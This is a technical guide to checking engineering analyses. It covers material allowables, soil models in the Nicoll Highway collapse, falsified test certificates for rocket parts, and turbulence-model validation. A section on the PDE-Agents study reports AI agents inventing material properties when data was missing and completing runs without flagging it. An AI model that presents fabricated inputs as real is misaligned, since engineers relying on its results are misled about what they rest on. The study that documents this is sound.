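Analysts most often leave out a configuration because it is temporary. The base of Sleipner A sank before it had a deck, and the pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed during construction in 2018. An unfinished structure may lack the bracing, supports or weight that the finished one relies on, but the model usually represents the finished one.

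The column with the 20 kN anchor can show how this works. Suppose the builders put up the walls before they pour the concrete floors, so that for a few weeks the column carries a dead load of only 40 kN. Because the stage is short, the designer assumes a wind speed a quarter lower than for the finished building, the kind of reduction that standards for construction loads allow. Wind force varies with the square of the speed, so the uplift from the wind falls from 110 to 62 kN. The combination is then

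0.9 × 40 − 62 = −26 kN

The half-built column pulls on its anchor 30% harder than the finished one ever will, even in a much weaker wind. To find this load case, the designer needs the construction sequence, which the drawings of the finished building don't show. On many projects, the contractor decides the sequence after the structural analysis is complete.

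## Material properties and the strength a design may count on

Supports, contacts and loads determine the demand on a part. The margin depends just as much on the part's capacity, which for the pump bracket was a single value of 250 MPa. Someone has to decide how far below the average strength such a value should be.

### From ten broken specimens to an allowable

Suppose a laboratory pulls ten specimens of an alloy until they break, at 458, 470, 482, 492, 500, 505, 510, 518, 528 and 537 MPa. The average is 500 MPa and the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is 25 MPa. A designer who counts on the average can expect about half of all parts to be weaker than that. Engineers therefore work with lower values:

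- The *characteristic value* in the European building codes is usually the strength that 95% of the material exceeds. If the ten specimens represented the alloy perfectly, it would be 500 − 1.645 × 25 = 459 MPa. The codes then reduce it by a resistance factor, the counterpart of the load factors.
- The *B-basis* value is one that at least 90% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence.
- The *A-basis* value is one that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence.

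The first percentage accounts for scatter in the material, and the confidence for the small number of specimens tested. The US Department of Defense's composite materials handbook, *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*, explains that if many laboratories each broke ten specimens and calculated a B-basis value, 95% of those values would be below the strength that 90% of the material actually exceeds.

For strengths that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the calculation is

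allowable = average − k × standard deviation

The tolerance factor k depends on the basis and on the number of specimens. For ten specimens, the tables in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* include 2.355, which is the factor for B-basis, and 3.981, the factor for A-basis:

B-basis = 500 − 2.355 × 25 = 441 MPa

A-basis = 500 − 3.981 × 25 = 400 MPa

Using the average in place of the A-basis value therefore overstates the strength by a quarter. The Department of Defense also gives an approximate formula for the B-basis factor with n specimens, accurate to 0.2% from n = 16 upwards:

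k ≈ 1.282 + exp(0.958 − 0.520 ln n + 3.19/n)

The 1.282 covers the scatter and would be enough if the laboratory had unlimited specimens. The second term pays for the shortage of specimens and shrinks roughly with the square root of n. If the average and the standard deviation stayed at 500 and 25 MPa, more testing would change the allowables like this:

| Specimens | B-basis (MPa) | A-basis (MPa) |
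|---|---|---|
| 5 | 415 | 356 |
| 10 | 441 | 400 |
| 30 | 456 | 423 |
| 100 | 462 | 433 |
| Unlimited | 468 | 442 |

The A-basis value for ten specimens is 100 MPa below the average. Scatter accounts for 58 MPa of this difference and the small sample for the other 42 MPa. A designer who needs more margin may find it cheaper to test twenty more specimens than to thicken the part.

US rules for large aircraft require A-basis strength where the failure of one member would destroy the component's structural integrity, and allow B-basis where other members would carry the load. The 250 MPa for the bracket is a specified minimum, which the Department of Defense calls an *S-basis* value, rather than an A- or B-basis value. The buyer rejects any material whose test sample falls below it, but nobody states what share of the accepted material exceeds 250 MPa.

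### How far to trust a small sample

Allowables calculated from a few specimens vary a great deal from sample to sample. In one of the US Department of Defense's examples, five specimens of a composite have an average strength of 232.6 ksi (1,604 MPa) and a B-basis value of 195 ksi (1,344 MPa). Another five specimens of the same material could give a B-basis value anywhere from 180 to 220 ksi, so an analyst who treats 195 ksi as a material constant is relying on the result of one small sample.

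The calculation also assumes a shape for the weak tail of the distribution, where ten specimens provide almost no evidence. Without that assumption, the simplest method is to take the weakest specimen as the allowable, and an A-basis value then needs at least 299 specimens. With 299, the chance that every specimen comes from the stronger 99% of the material is 0.99^299, just under the 5% that the definition allows.

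A small sample can overestimate an alloy's strength if it comes from a single batch. Suppose the alloy's standard deviation of 25 MPa combines variation between batches (20 MPa) and within each batch (15 MPa). The squares add, so 20² + 15² = 25². A laboratory that takes all ten specimens from one batch measures only the 15 MPa variation. If that batch is one between-batch standard deviation stronger than average, its mean is 520 MPa and the A-basis value is 520 − 3.981 × 15 = 460 MPa, although the strength that 99% of the alloy exceeds is 442 MPa.

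The Department of Defense therefore warns against pooling specimens without first testing whether the batches differ. By its rule of thumb, ten specimens from two batches give an allowable about as reproducible as one from three or four specimens, each from a different batch. A reviewer thus needs to know how many batches the specimens came from, as well as how many specimens were tested.

### Why rerunning the model may not expose a wrong strength

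With the hot pipe pressing on the pump, the stress in the bracket's arm is 265 MPa and the margin is −0.06. If the analyst replaces the yield strength of 250 MPa with the 310 MPa recorded for a test piece on a steel maker's certificate, the margin rises to 0.17 and the bracket passes. Refining the mesh, switching to another program or rebuilding the model from the drawings will still give a stress of 265 MPa, so these checks will not reveal the change in strength.

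The arm is *statically determinate*, so the balance of forces alone fixes the load in every part. Its stress is the bending moment divided by a number that depends only on the geometry of the cross-section, so neither the stiffness nor the strength of the steel affects it. A linear analysis needs the stiffness to calculate the sag, but it doesn't need the strength. The analyst uses the strength only once, in the final division that compares it with the stress. It is often kept in a spreadsheet or the report, so a reviewer who checks only the input file may never see it.

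Stiffness affects the stresses in a statically indeterminate structure because the parts share the load in proportion to their stiffness. If a steel bar and an aluminium bar of the same size are stretched side by side by the same amount, the steel bar carries three quarters of the load and the aluminium bar one quarter. An analyst who enters steel for both gets equal shares and understates the force in the steel bar by a third. If both stiffnesses are wrong by the same factor, the shares do not change, so an analyst who checks only stress can miss the error. The material's strength does not affect the calculated stresses unless the model allows yielding.

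### Conditions that lower the strength

An allowable applies to the conditions of the tests behind it. Those are often dry specimens of moderate thickness at room temperature, pulled once in their strongest direction. The part may work in quite different conditions:

| Condition | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Structural steel keeps a little less than half of its yield strength at 600 °C; aluminium alloys weaken well below that |
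| Moisture | Composites with a polymer resin lose compressive strength when they have absorbed water, especially when hot |
| Welds | The aluminium alloy 6061-T6 yields at about 240 MPa, but at about 115 MPa beside a weld |
| Thickness | Steel sold as S355 has a minimum yield strength of 355 MPa up to 16 mm thick, and 315 MPa at 100 mm |
| Direction | Softwood is some thirty times weaker in tension across the grain than along it |
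| Fatigue | Under two million load cycles, the poorest welded details in the European steel code can take a stress range of only 36 MPa |

These reductions accumulate. If heat and moisture each take 10% off the alloy's A-basis value of 400 MPa, 324 MPa remains, and an analyst who used the average of 500 MPa has overstated the strength by 54%. Multiplying the factors gives only an estimate, because heat and moisture together can weaken a resin more than separate tests of each would suggest. Laboratories therefore also test hot, wet specimens.

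Weld fatigue matters for the pump bracket because the workshop welds the arm to the back plate where the bending is greatest. A pump running at 1,500 revolutions per minute can produce two million load cycles in less than a day. Stronger steel would hardly help, since an ordinary weld has about the same fatigue strength in weak and strong steels.

The US Department of Defense states that all its formulas rely on the assumption that the tests measure the property the design needs. If they don't, no statistical procedure can correct the result.

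### The Nicoll Highway collapse

On 20 April 2004, a deep excavation for Singapore's Circle Line metro caved in beside the Nicoll Highway. Endicott's *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* describes the collapse of a section 80 m long and 30 m deep. Six lanes of the highway sank by as much as 13 m, and four construction workers died.

Concrete walls held back the soft clay on both sides of the pit. Steel props called *struts* crossed the pit at several levels and pressed against *walers*, horizontal beams along the walls. The designers used the finite element program Plaxis to predict the forces on this system.

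The designers needed the clay's *undrained shear strength*, its resistance to sliding while water is trapped between its grains. Water leaves clay so slowly that this is the strength available while a pit is open. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2021), a designer can enter the value directly or let the Plaxis software derive it from the clay's cohesion c′ and friction angle φ′. The designers chose to derive it, an approach known as Method A, because they could then count on the strength that clay gains as water drains out and the grains pack together, which made the design cheaper.

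In the simple soil model they used, the derived strength is

s = c′ cos φ′ + p′ sin φ′

Here p′ is the average of the largest and smallest pressures that the grains exert on one another. The model keeps p′ at its starting value until the clay fails. In real soft clay, shearing pushes the grains toward a closer packing, but the trapped water resists and takes over part of the load, so p′ falls.

For a clay with no cohesion, sin φ′ = 0.4, and grain pressures of 100 kPa vertically and 60 kPa horizontally, the model uses p′ = 80 kPa and gives a strength of 32 kPa. If p′ actually falls to 53 kPa before the clay fails, the strength is 21 kPa, and the model has overstated it by half. These numbers are illustrative, but Tunnels & Tunnelling, reporting a talk by an engineer named Davies, says that Method A overestimated the undrained strength at the site by a similar amount, some 50%. Davies also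 discussed tests in which a probe pushed into the ground found practically no gain in strength with depth in the lower clay, whereas the formula gives a strength that rises with p′, which normally increases with depth.

The error did more damage here than a wrong strength does in the pump bracket. The clay loads the wall on one side and supports it on the other, so overestimating its strength lowered the calculated load on the wall as well as raising the calculated resistance. But rerunning the model with measured undrained strengths entered directly could have exposed the error, because the designers would have seen the forces on the wall change.

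The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), a press release with the inquiry's executive summary, identifies two critical design errors, one in the soil model and one in the connections between struts and walers. The connection error, together with departures from the design during construction, left the strut-waler system about 50% weaker than it should have been. Even with the right soil strength, a system designed to be twice as strong as necessary would have had no margin left. The collapse began when the connections at the ninth level of struts failed and the rest of the system could not take the extra load. Like the loss of Sleipner A, the collapse does not show what the analysis error would have done alone.

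The builder had evidence that the model was wrong. Readings from instruments in the walls repeatedly exceeded their review levels, and engineers carried out two *back analyses*, in which they adjusted the model's inputs to match the measured movements. An honest back analysis can reveal that the assumed soil strength is wrong. The inquiry found both analyses flawed, and all the experts agreed that work should have stopped on the basis of the second. The committee warned that a back analysis is dangerous once it "degenerates into a curve fitting exercise" to justify carrying on.

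Deriving strength from friction and grain pressure can be sound. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* used a more advanced model of this kind, with inputs taken directly from high-quality laboratory tests that became available only after the inquiry. The model's results came reasonably close to the measured wall movements and strut loads. The measurements were already known, so this was not a blind prediction, but the match suggests that the fault lay in how the simple model treated soft clay.

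### False certificates for rocket parts

Every method so far depends on genuine test results. Taurus XL rockets failed to deliver NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and its Glory satellite in 2011. Both times, the fairing, the clamshell cover that protects the satellite as it climbs through the atmosphere, did not separate on command. The first public summaries gave no technical root cause.

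Engineers in NASA's Launch Services Program traced the failures, after years of investigation and testing, to aluminium in the fairing's *frangible joint*, which an explosive charge breaks open. NASA announced in 2019 that the supplier, Sapa Profiles, had altered test results and given the rocket's manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, false certificates for that metal. The engineers' findings had led NASA's inspector general and the US Department of Justice to investigate, and the department's case covered thousands of falsified certificates sent to hundreds of customers over 19 years. Sapa agreed to pay $46 million, and NASA put its own loss at more than $700 million.

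The evidence for the fraud is stronger than the evidence for its role in the launch failures. Occupational Health & Safety's *Faulty Materials Caused Two Launch Failures* (2019) reports that, in court documents, the company and its parent admitted altering the results of tensile tests, in which a machine slowly stretches a sample until it tears. But the company disputes NASA's position on the failures, and no court has determined liability. NASA's announcement gives no measured properties for the metal, so an outsider can't calculate whether the joint should have broken.

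In a joint that has to break, metal that is too strong or too ductile can be as harmful as weak metal is in a bracket. Assuming a low strength is therefore no longer the safe choice, and the designer needs an upper limit on both properties as well as an allowable.

Changing even a few test results can raise an allowable noticeably, because it affects both the average and the scatter. Suppose someone changes the results for the two weakest of the ten specimens from 458 and 470 MPa to 490 MPa. The average rises only from 500 to 505 MPa, but the standard deviation falls from 25 to 18 MPa. The A-basis value therefore rises from 400 to about 433 MPa. The altered list looks normal, and a reviewer who repeats the arithmetic will get the same result.

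Independent tests of the delivered metal can catch this. NASA does some testing of its own but says it can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify them. A reviewer with a small budget should spend it on testing the parts whose margin depends most on the metal's strength. The samples should come from the delivered stock, since a dishonest supplier could send better samples. Asking the laboratory for the original machine records, instead of relying on the supplier's summary, costs less than new tests.

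### Three materials that do not exist

A false value can enter an analysis without anyone intending it. In *PDE-Agents*, Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026) tested a system of AI agents that set up and run heat-flow simulations from a written request. The researchers invented three materials, called Novidium, Cryonite and Pyrathane, and stored their properties only in the system's reference database. Ten of the fifty test tasks used these materials.

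Without the database, the system completed all ten tasks by making up the missing values. The researchers scored each run by subtracting the average relative error in conductivity, density and heat capacity from 1. The average score was 0.34 without the database and 1.00 for the best version with it. Pyrathane's conductivity was supposed to be 312 W/(m·K), almost as high as copper's. The system used different values from run to run, all between 0.15 and 0.35, which made Pyrathane an insulator.

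In one task, the wrong values produced a peak temperature of 2,949 K instead of 2,000 K. A careful reader would notice the error because the material could not physically become hotter than it was at the start. But in three other tasks, the temperatures were right to within 0.1 K even though the conductivity was wrong by 64% or more. These were steady problems with a uniform material and fixed temperatures at the edges, where the temperature pattern does not depend on the conductivity. Similarly, the stress in the bracket's arm does not depend on which steel is used.

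Other results from the same runs would have been wrong. The heat flowing through each square metre of a slab is the conductivity times the temperature difference divided by the thickness. For a slab of Pyrathane 1 m thick with a temperature difference of 100 K, the heat flow is 31,200 W per square metre with the true conductivity and 15 W with the lowest invented one. An engineer who sized a cooling system from the run with the lowest value would be wrong by a factor of about 2,000, even though the temperatures in the model would look right.

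The experiment was deliberately extreme, since no language model could have learned the properties of a newly invented material. The published averages imply a score of about 0.91 on the other forty tasks, both without the database and with its best version, so the database's whole advantage in this score came from the invented materials. The agents ran on openly available models, so the result is weak evidence of how often the strongest current systems would guess. An agent that stopped to ask also got no credit, because a run that did not finish counted as zero.

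Real projects use materials that a model's training data is unlikely to cover, such as a supplier's new alloy or a company's own composite. Access to a database alone did not solve the problem. When Adhikari and colleagues forced the agents to consult it before every run, one of the ten tasks timed out and the other nine averaged 0.89. The perfect score came from a version that gave the agent similar past runs, with their correct values, before it began.

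One of the system's automatic checks covered material properties, but it flagged only values of zero or less. A conductivity of 0.15 passes that check. A reviewer who asked for the data sheet behind that value would have found there was none.

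## Turbulence models: when the choice of equations decides the flow result

The uncertain quantity in a flow analysis is usually the turbulent viscosity, which represents the effect of turbulence. It is much larger than the fluid's own viscosity, or resistance to shearing, for which published values agree closely in fluids such as water and air. No data sheet lists the turbulent viscosity, because it depends on the flow. The program computes it from the turbulence model that the analyst selects.

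### What averaging leaves out

The Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the motion of ordinary fluids, already describe turbulence, but simulating every eddy takes far too much computing power for everyday design. Over a wind-tunnel model half a metre long, the eddies range from a few centimetres to less than a tenth of a millimetre across. Most engineers only need the average flow, so they average the equations instead, an approach called *Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes* (RANS).

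Let u be the speed of the air along a wall and v its speed away from the wall. Each is an average plus a fluctuation, u = U + u′ and v = V + v′. The fluctuations average to zero, but their product need not. With angle brackets for the average,

⟨uv⟩ = UV + ⟨u′v′⟩

Suppose the air spends half its time moving along the wall at 12 m/s while sinking at 1 m/s, and the other half moving at 8 m/s while rising at 1 m/s. Real turbulence is far less regular, but it is averaged the same way. The average speeds are U = 10 m/s and V = 0 m/s, so the product of the averages, UV, is zero. The average of the product is (12 × (−1) + 8 × 1)/2 = −2 m²/s². Because the sinking air moves along the wall faster than the rising air, turbulence carries momentum towards the wall even though the average flow does not move towards it.

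Multiplying this by the density of air, 1.2 kg/m³, gives a stress of 2.4 Pa, called a *Reynolds stress*. If the average speed rises by 1 m/s for each millimetre from the wall, the air's viscosity produces a stress of only 0.018 Pa. The Reynolds stress, which is the term that averaging added, is more than 100 times larger.

In three dimensions there are six of these stresses. The four averaged equations for mass and momentum therefore contain ten unknowns: the pressure, three average velocity components and the six stresses. Modellers can derive exact equations for the stresses, but those contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, and the equations for these averages contain averages of four, so at some point the modeller has to replace an unknown with an assumption.

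The most common assumption is that turbulence acts like extra viscosity. For flow along a wall,

−ρ⟨u′v′⟩ = μ_t dU/dy

where ρ is the density, dU/dy the rate at which the average speed changes with distance from the wall, and μ_t the *eddy viscosity*. In the example, μ_t is 2.4/1,000 = 0.0024 Pa·s, about 130 times the viscosity of air. The formula ties the stress to the average flow at the same point. This works well where the flow changes slowly along a surface, because the turbulence has time to adjust. It works less well where the flow breaks away from the surface, because the eddies there formed upstream under different conditions.

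### The models in the menu

The *Spalart-Allmaras* model (SA), developed for flow over wings, solves one extra equation for a quantity closely related to the eddy viscosity. The *k-epsilon* model solves two, one for the energy k of the turbulence and one for the rate ε at which that energy turns into heat, and sets

μ_t = 0.09 ρk²/ε

The *k-omega SST* model replaces ε near the wall with ω, which is roughly ε/(0.09k) and behaves better there. It also caps the shear stress at about 0.31ρk, because the stress in a boundary layer, the slow layer of fluid next to a surface, seldom exceeds that. The cap lets SST predict separation in flows that k-epsilon predicts will stay attached.

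*Reynolds-stress* models drop the eddy viscosity and solve an equation for each of the six stresses, plus one for the size or lifetime of the eddies. They must still approximate how pressure fluctuations shift energy between directions. *Scale-resolving* methods compute the larger eddies as they move and model only the small ones. Near a wall, even the important eddies are tiny, so hybrid methods switch to RANS there, and *wall-modelled large-eddy simulation* (WMLES) uses a formula for the wall friction.

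| Method | Extra equations | Suited to | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spalart-Allmaras | 1 | Attached flow over wings and bodies | Separated flow, jets |
| k-epsilon | 2 | Flow away from walls, simple ducts | Separates too late or not at all on smooth surfaces |
| k-omega SST | 2 | Attached flow, onset of separation | Separated regions often too long |
| Reynolds-stress | 7 | Swirl, curvature, flow in corners | Hard to converge; not reliably better in separated flow |
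| Hybrid and WMLES | Varies | Large separated regions | Cost, and the treatment of the wall |

Solving one or two extra equations adds little computing time to a RANS run. A scale-resolving run takes far more computing time because it has to follow the eddies through thousands of time steps, and it is also harder to mesh well. *Insights on High-Lift Prediction Using Current Generation CFD Technology*, an article by the flow-software company Cadence, calls for firmer guidelines on meshing complex aircraft shapes for these methods.

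### A hump in a wind tunnel

NASA's Turbulence Modeling Resource describes a standard test of these models in *2DWMH*. Air at 34.6 m/s flows over a smooth hump 420 mm long. Behind the crest, the air slows and its pressure rises. The air closest to the wall has too little momentum to move against that pressure, so it stops and reverses, and the main flow separates from the surface. Turbulence then mixes fast air down towards the wall until the flow reattaches.

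In the experiment, the flow separated at 0.665 hump lengths from the front and reattached at about 1.11, forming a 187 mm bubble of reversed flow. A typical RANS calculation makes the bubble about 35% too long, or roughly 252 mm. If it predicts the separation point correctly, it places reattachment at about 1.27. The Turbulence Modeling Resource gives results for six models, including SA, SST and a Reynolds-stress model, and describes the case as a challenge for every known RANS model. RANS models tend to underpredict the turbulent stress above the bubble, so too little fast air reaches the wall and the flow reattaches too late.

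An analyst can refine the mesh to show that such a gap is modelling error. Suppose three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, give reattachment at 1.240, 1.260 and 1.265 (figures invented to match the 35%). Richardson extrapolation at second order gives 1.267. The numerical error on the finest mesh is then about 0.002, while its result is nearly 0.16 from the measured 1.11.

Not all the published hump results meet that standard. Turbulence Modeling Resource's *2D NASA Wall-Mounted Hump Separated Flow Validation Case (no plenum)* notes that its SST results lack thorough grid studies. The evidence for modelling error is still strong, because the experimenters measured the turbulent stresses as well as the separation bubble. The modelled stresses are too low where, according to the theory, they should matter, and a coarse mesh would not explain why so many models err in the same direction.

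The hump, however, mainly tests how well a model predicts reattachment. According to ERCOFTAC's *UFR 3-34 Description*, part of a European collection of flow test cases, the surface behind the crest bends so abruptly that the separation point is fairly easy to predict. A model that does well here could still misjudge where the flow separates from a gently curved wing. Methods that compute the eddies directly can also be inaccurate. In hybrid methods, the large eddies can take too long to form after the switch from RANS, and ERCOFTAC reports significant deviations from experiment for this reason.

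### Aircraft near cruise

Since 2001, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has run exercises in which many teams simulate the same aircraft. In the first Drag Prediction Workshop, 18 participants used 14 programs, and no turbulence model or type of mesh was more accurate than the others. The average predicted drag was fairly accurate, but the individual results varied more than the organisers wanted.

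The teams in the seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop agreed well up to a lift coefficient of about 0.61, according to the workshop's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024). (A lift coefficient is the lift divided by the wing area and the pressure of the oncoming air.) Above that, where the flow starts to separate from the wing and the nose pitches up, the results spread widely. The chart somewhat overstates the agreement near cruise, because the organisers shifted the curves to match the experiment there. Engineers at the German aerospace centre DLR reach a similar view in *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (2024). They consider computed differences between designs acceptably accurate near cruise, but still see significant difficulties with absolute values and other flight conditions.

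Those other conditions matter for safety and certification. Shock waves on a transonic aircraft's wing can make the flow separate, and manufacturers too often discover the resulting problems in flight tests. AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII* (2024) reports that only five solutions in the sixth workshop matched the test data beyond the start of pitch-up.

The organisers have not separated how much of this scatter comes from the turbulence model, the mesh and the program. Finding its source was the first task for a working group in the eighth workshop, which AIAA scheduled for June 2026. AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 All-Hands Meeting and Mini Workshop 1* (2025) sets out the group's plan: measure the scatter on a two-dimensional wing section, find the causes on an even simpler shape, return to the section to show that the scatter has shrunk, and only then move to a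 full wing. This order is sensible because the effect of a turbulence model is hard to see while the programs still give different results for an easy case.

### Aircraft near stall

The High-Lift Prediction Workshop, a sister series, deals with aircraft at landing speeds, where the wing is close to *stall*, the loss of lift that follows when the flow separates over much of it. For the fifth edition in August 2024, 26 teams from ten countries submitted 224 sets of RANS results on fixed families of meshes. The easiest case was a wing and body without flaps, at an angle of 11° to the oncoming air. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop's *Fixed-Grid Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) Technical Focus Group (TFG)* (2024) compares standard SA with a version that corrects for rotation and for a more complex relation between stress and flow. Drag here is in *counts*, or ten-thousandths of the drag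 coefficient:

| | Lift coefficient | Drag (counts) | Pitching moment coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SA, all results | 1.075 to 1.085 | 635 to 660 | −0.070 to −0.064 |
| Standard SA, converged results | 1.075 to 1.080 | 635 to 640 | −0.068 to −0.065 |
| Corrected SA, all results | 1.066 to 1.081 | 630 to 694 | −0.063 to −0.056 |
| Corrected SA, converged results | 1.067 to 1.071 | 630 to 636 | −0.061 to −0.058 |

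Among the converged results, the two versions give distinct values for lift and pitching moment, regardless of program or mesh. Switching versions changes the lift coefficient by about 0.009, but the full set of results for standard SA alone spans 0.010 because of differences in mesh and solver and incomplete convergence. For drag, the numerical spread exceeds the difference between versions by much more. The versions differ by about 5 counts, while uncontrolled numerical effects spread the results by 25 counts for one and 64 for the other.

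Some of the narrowing in the converged rows could come from how the results were selected. The organisers removed the unconverged results for standard SA and also every result on one family of meshes.

With a tail added to the same wing and body, converged SA results agreed up to 14°. At 15° the organisers found none they could select. The next configuration had *slats*, movable panels along the front edge of the wing that delay stall. All the computed results here use SA, and the measurements come from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA:

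| Angle | Computed lift coefficient | Measured lift coefficient | Spread in drag (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.015 to 1.030 | 1.015 | 57 |
| 17.7° | 1.63 to 1.71 | 1.69 | 75 |
| 21.5° | 1.69 to 1.93 | 1.97 | 670 |
| 23.8° | 1.81 to 2.15 | 2.08 | 700 |

(The slides list 70 counts for the last row, but their limits are 700 counts apart.) Every team here used some version of the same turbulence model, so the choice of model can't account for the 17% spread in lift at the highest angle.

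Much of the trouble started at the small brackets that hold the slats. Many solutions contained wedge-shaped regions of separated flow behind the brackets. Participants nicknamed these regions "pizza" slices, and they appeared behind different brackets in different solutions. Hidemasa Yasuda of Kawasaki Heavy Industries found that changing the mesh around the brackets altered the separation pattern even at 6°. Andrew Wick of Helden Aerospace removed the brackets at 10°, and his solution converged completely. One team kept the brackets and eliminated the slices at every angle up to 23.8° by using a specially built mesh.

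Some flows may also have more than one RANS solution. *RANS Prediction of Aerodynamic Characteristics of CRM-HL Configuration Using OpenFOAM* (2025) reports two separation patterns at the same angle for two of the workshop's cases. The result for such a flow can depend on whether the analyst started the run from still air or from the solution at a neighbouring angle.

The workshop's organisers and its RANS group interpret these results differently. In the High-Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024), the organisers see convincing evidence that RANS models cannot reliably predict separated flow. The RANS group concluded that nobody could yet assess the models' accuracy for the complex configurations at high angles, because the solutions had not converged. High-Lift Prediction Workshop (2026) repeats that conclusion in slides for the sixth edition. The group's position fits the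 stall results better, because the organisers relied partly on the false separation behind the brackets, which they tie to poor convergence. The hump is better evidence against RANS because its geometry is much simpler.

Scale-resolving methods did better than RANS near stall. For the full landing configuration near maximum lift, the scatter in lift coefficient, which the organisers measured as about 3.5 standard deviations, was 0.47 for RANS and 0.19 for hybrid methods and for WMLES. The organisers also found that the scale-resolving methods produced more realistic flow patterns past stall. NASA aims to predict maximum lift to within 5%, mainly with WMLES. At a lift coefficient of 2.1, 5% is about 0.1.

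At low angles the order was reversed. For the same aircraft, the scatter was 0.10 with RANS, 0.17 with WMLES and 0.26 with hybrid methods, and about half of the WMLES teams predicted far too little flow separation over the flaps. A method that needs more computation is therefore not automatically more reliable, and the organisers add that its results mean little without a fine enough mesh.

Although the teams' absolute lift values differed greatly, most teams predicted a similar change in lift as the *Reynolds number* rose. This number is speed times size divided by viscosity, and it is higher for a full-sized aircraft than for a small wind-tunnel model. Comparing two designs or conditions with one program, one turbulence model and similar meshes cancels part of the error, provided the separation pattern stays the same.

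### What enters the flow, and what happens at the wall

A turbulence model also needs values at the boundaries of the computed region. *Errors and uncertainties in CFD validation for non-equilibrium turbulent boundary layer flows* (2024) names the RANS model and the differences between the computed set-up and the real wind tunnel as two major sources of error when CFD results are compared with wind-tunnel measurements. An analyst who attributes every disagreement to the turbulence model may therefore change the wrong input.

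At the inflow, the analyst usually enters a *turbulence intensity* I, the typical fluctuation divided by the average speed. The program converts it to

k = 1.5 (I U)²

At the hump's 34.6 m/s, a turbulence intensity of 1% gives a turbulent kinetic energy k of 0.18 m²/s², and an intensity of 5% gives 4.5 m²/s², 25 times as much. If the eddies are the same size in both cases, the incoming eddy viscosity is five times as high. Intensity decays downstream, so moving the inlet further away also changes the intensity at the object. Some programs offer 5% as a default, which is far too high for a good wind tunnel.

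The thickness of the incoming boundary layer matters as much. In the hump experiment it was about 35 mm, measured some 0.9 m ahead of the hump. By a standard flat-wall formula, the layer reaches this thickness after the air has travelled about 2 m along the wall. With only 0.5 m of wall upstream of the measurement point, the computed layer would be about 11 mm thick there, and the air near the wall would be moving much faster at the hump than it was in the tunnel. The test case therefore prescribes a long enough wall upstream. It also shapes the upper boundary to mimic the narrowing of the flow by the tunnel's end plates.

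The analyst also has to decide where the boundary layer changes from laminar to turbulent. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop told RANS teams to treat the flow in its simplest case as turbulent from the start. In WMLES runs of the same case, the organisers found that the treatment of transition strongly affected the amount of separation predicted. For the wing with slats, some teams added a sensor that effectively kept the flow over the slats laminar, and their predicted maximum lift moved sharply towards the measured value. The organisers doubt that this makes the method truly predictive. One run with the sensor used a fairly coarse mesh, while results on a very fine mesh without it seemed to settle at a lower lift.

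At the wall itself, the analyst either resolves the thin innermost layer or replaces it with a formula, called a *wall function*. The usual measure of distance from the wall is

y⁺ = y √(τ_w/ρ) / ν

where τ_w is the friction stress at the wall and ν the viscosity divided by the density. To resolve the layer, the first cell should have a y⁺ of about 1. Wall functions usually need it between about 30 and 300. For the air approaching the hump, with a wall stress of around 2 Pa, a y⁺ of 1 is about 0.01 mm and a y⁺ of 30 is about 0.3 mm. A first cell between 5 and 30 suits neither method unless the program blends the two.

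The required distance depends on the Reynolds number. Relative to the wing, the first cell must be about 20 times thinner at 30 million, the highest Reynolds number in the workshop, than at 1.05 million, the lowest. An analyst who reuses the wind-tunnel mesh for the full-sized aircraft therefore changes the wall treatment, even if the solver settings stay the same.

Standard wall functions assume a velocity profile typical of attached flow. That profile no longer applies at separation and reattachment, where the wall friction passes through zero, so wall functions are least reliable at the points that determine the length of the separation bubble. WMLES also uses a wall model, and refining the mesh changes where that model takes its input from the flow. The organisers therefore see no reason to expect the result to approach its final value steadily. A WMLES mesh study partly tests the physical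 assumptions as well as the mesh resolution.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should first ask for a second run on the same mesh, with only the turbulence model changed, and compare the quantity that the decision depends on. If the flow stays attached in both runs and the margin barely changes, the choice of model has little effect on the result. If separation matters, agreement between two similar models is weak evidence. SA and SST both rely on an eddy viscosity and can both predict too long a separation bubble for the hump, so they could agree because they share an error. When separation matters, the second run should therefore use a Reynolds-stress model or a scale-resolving method, at least at the worst condition.

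Next, the reviewer needs a validation case with the same kind of separation, which the analyst has computed with the same program, turbulence model and wall treatment. A step in a channel is a fair comparison for a sudden widening in the pipe at the pump's outlet, where a sharp edge fixes the separation point, but not for a gently widening duct, where the model has to predict that point. A wing with shock waves needs a validation case with shock waves. Good agreement for attached flow is weak evidence that the model will be accurate for any of these flows.

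The near-wall data should include the number of cells across the boundary layer and a map of y⁺ over the whole surface at the operating speed, not just the average y⁺. The reviewer should also see how the main forces changed during the run and the remaining imbalance in the equations. The high-lift teams accepted a result only if the forces varied by less than 1%, or kept to a steady pattern, over the last fifth of the iterations. Many of their solutions near stall failed even this modest requirement.

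Finally, the analyst should give the reason for choosing the model. If the reason is that it was the default, nobody has considered the question yet. Agreement with a test is a useful reason only if the analyst chose the model before seeing the test results, because with six models available, one may come close by luck. The reviewer should ask which other models the analyst tried and see those results as well.

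## A worked case: the Florida International University bridge

The engineers who designed a footbridge for Florida International University, in Miami, had four computer models of it. One model gave about twice as much force at the joint that later failed as the two they relied on. On 15 March 2018, during construction, that joint broke and the main span fell onto a road where cars were stopped at a red light. Six people died. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) attributes the collapse to the designers' errors in calculating both load and capacity, and includes enough of their numbers for a reader to repeat the main checks by hand.

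### A truss made of concrete

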